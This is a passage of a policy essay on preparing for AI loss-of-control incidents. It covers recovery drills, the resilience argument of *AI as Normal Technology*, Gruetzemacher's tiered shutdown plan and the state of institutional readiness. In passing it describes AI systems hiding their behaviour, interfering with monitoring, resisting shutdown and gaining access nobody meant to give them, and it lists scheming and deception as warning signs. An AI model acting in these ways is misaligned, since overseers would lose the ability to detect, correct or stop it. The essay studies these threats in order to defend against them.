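Comparing how fast a failure could unfold with how fast people could stop it is useful because people can measure most of the inputs, including how long they take to notice a problem, how many copies of a model are running and how long it takes to stop them all. An annual drill would show whether those times were getting longer or shorter. Failures are likely to unfold faster as developers run more copies and give them faster access to more systems, so a response time that was adequate last year may be too slow this year.

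However, the example assumes that the malfunction doesn't react to the technicians. An AI system that was concealing its behaviour would appear to work normally until it acted, and one that could interfere with monitoring would slow down the correction. A drill with a cooperative system therefore gives the shortest time in which people could regain control, and a real recovery could take much longer.

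### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make one of the best-known cases for relying on recovery in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because firms take a long time to reorganise their work around a new technology and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, AI will spread slowly, and people will have many opportunities to correct what goes wrong.

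They mainly recommend resilience, by which they mean preparing in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. This includes sharing information about incidents and strengthening defences that any attacker would have to get past, such as software security and public health. They prefer resilience to keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few approved developers. They argue that such restrictions are hard to enforce as the technology gets cheaper, and that a world relying on them has a single point of failure, because it would be unprepared if even one model leaked.

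This is a strong argument for most of the failures in the table. After weights have leaked, stronger defences are nearly the only remedy left. Resilience also doesn't depend on guessing which failure will come first, which Wildavsky saw as its advantage. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND researcher extends the argument to national policy, reasoning that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life.

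Narayanan and Kapoor regard a catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong goals as the most speculative risk they discuss. They distinguish a system's intelligence from the power people give it, and stress that people can withhold power through ordinary means such as audits and limits on access. These measures reduce the risk of loss of control, because an AI system has less to take over when infrastructure is secure. Carlsmith recommends similar measures for that reason.

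But resilience can help after a loss of control only if the AI system cannot reach the spare capacity. Maersk's directory, for example, survived only on a machine that happened to be disconnected. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence also depends on their forecast of slow adoption. If firms hand over important decisions quickly, or if AI systems gain access nobody meant to give them, people will have fewer chances to correct mistakes than the essay assumes. The agents of 2026 gained unintended access several times, although they did not keep it.

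### Who would respond to a loss of control

If prevention fails, someone has to decide that control has been lost and then respond. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND found that governments and developers were poorly prepared to do either, with no common framework for analysing such an event and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Somani and her colleagues also warned that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

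The most concrete plan for what to shut down is Gruetzemacher's. He sorts responses by how much ordinary infrastructure they would disrupt.

| Severity | Who would act | What they could shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | The developer or the operator of a data centre | One AI system, up to a whole data centre |
| Class 1 | National authorities, working with other countries | Groups of data centres, parts of the network, autonomous robots |
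| Class 2 | The highest political leaders | Electric power and industrial production |

Gruetzemacher separates accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI system. For accidents, such as many agents triggering one another faster than people can follow, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading passes its safe limit. A circuit-breaker should disconnect the system if the breaker itself stops working, much as a space probe could return to its previous software after a few days without contact. If an AI system is resisting, he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe steps. Officials would authorise these one at a time and keep them in force until they had verified that the danger was over.

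An automatic breaker needs a measurable trigger, and some losses of control may not have one. Gruetzemacher counts gradual dependence on AI as an accident, but hospital staff who slowly forget how to work without it never cross a threshold that a machine could detect. Regularly working for a day without the system would probably reveal the problem sooner. For more sudden dangers, the Institute for Security and Technology proposes seven warning signs in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, including scheming, deception and the manipulation of users. It wants organisations to agree on their responses before these signs reach a critical level.

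The Class 2 measures may be almost unusable. Gruetzemacher expects them to disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people, and he would require very strong evidence before anyone used them. He concedes that such evidence may not arrive quickly. To see the difficulty, assume that a shutdown would kill 100,000 people and would certainly prevent a disaster that would otherwise kill a billion. A leader who only compared expected deaths would order it whenever the chance of the disaster exceeded

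100,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.01%.

At that threshold, all but one in 10,000 shutdowns would be false alarms, each killing 100,000 people. Few leaders would give such an order, and one who waited for near certainty might give it too late. Gruetzemacher's best suggestion is to make a shutdown less deadly by stockpiling food and medical supplies and installing backup power. If a shutdown would kill 1,000 people instead of 100,000, a government could recover from a false alarm. These preparations would also help after an earthquake or an ordinary cyberattack, so the money would not be wasted even if no AI system ever got out of control.

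### How ready the institutions are

Laws and company policies have begun to mention loss of control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds the term in California's SB 53, a bill in the US Senate, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and some developers' safety policies. The playbook proposes combining emergency response with testing before release, limits on where a system may be used and continuous monitoring.

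The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, notes that California, New York and the European Union require developers to report AI incidents, but that the United States has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. China has gone further on paper by listing AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics in its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Being listed makes it easier to assign staff and money, but doesn't show that anyone has worked out which machines to disconnect.

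If an AI system running in several countries failed, all of them would also need to respond. Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests extending existing arrangements. The Financial Stability Board, through which financial authorities coordinate during a crisis, could prepare for market shocks caused by AI, and a United Nations office could write procedures for cross-border incidents. Neither would have to wait for a new treaty. But these bodies coordinate governments and have no power to switch off a data centre, so national authorities and private companies would still have to act.

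Practice is uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic both carried out real Class 0 measures in 2026 by stopping training runs or tests. For larger crises, RAND has been running exercises called Day After AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI with a wide range of human-level abilities. Participants play the senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to a sudden crisis involving advanced AI.

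Such an exercise can reveal that two departments each expect the other to take charge, or that nobody in the room knows whom to call at a cloud company. It can't show how long the company would take to shut down a region, whether its engineers could still log in to do it, or what else would stop working. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers hold regular training exercises of their own. Governments could also ask for a physical test. A cloud company would disconnect one small region at an agreed hour while observers timed the shutdown and listed the hospitals, shops and payment systems that lost service. The company would then have to restore the region using only staff, passwords and equipment outside it.
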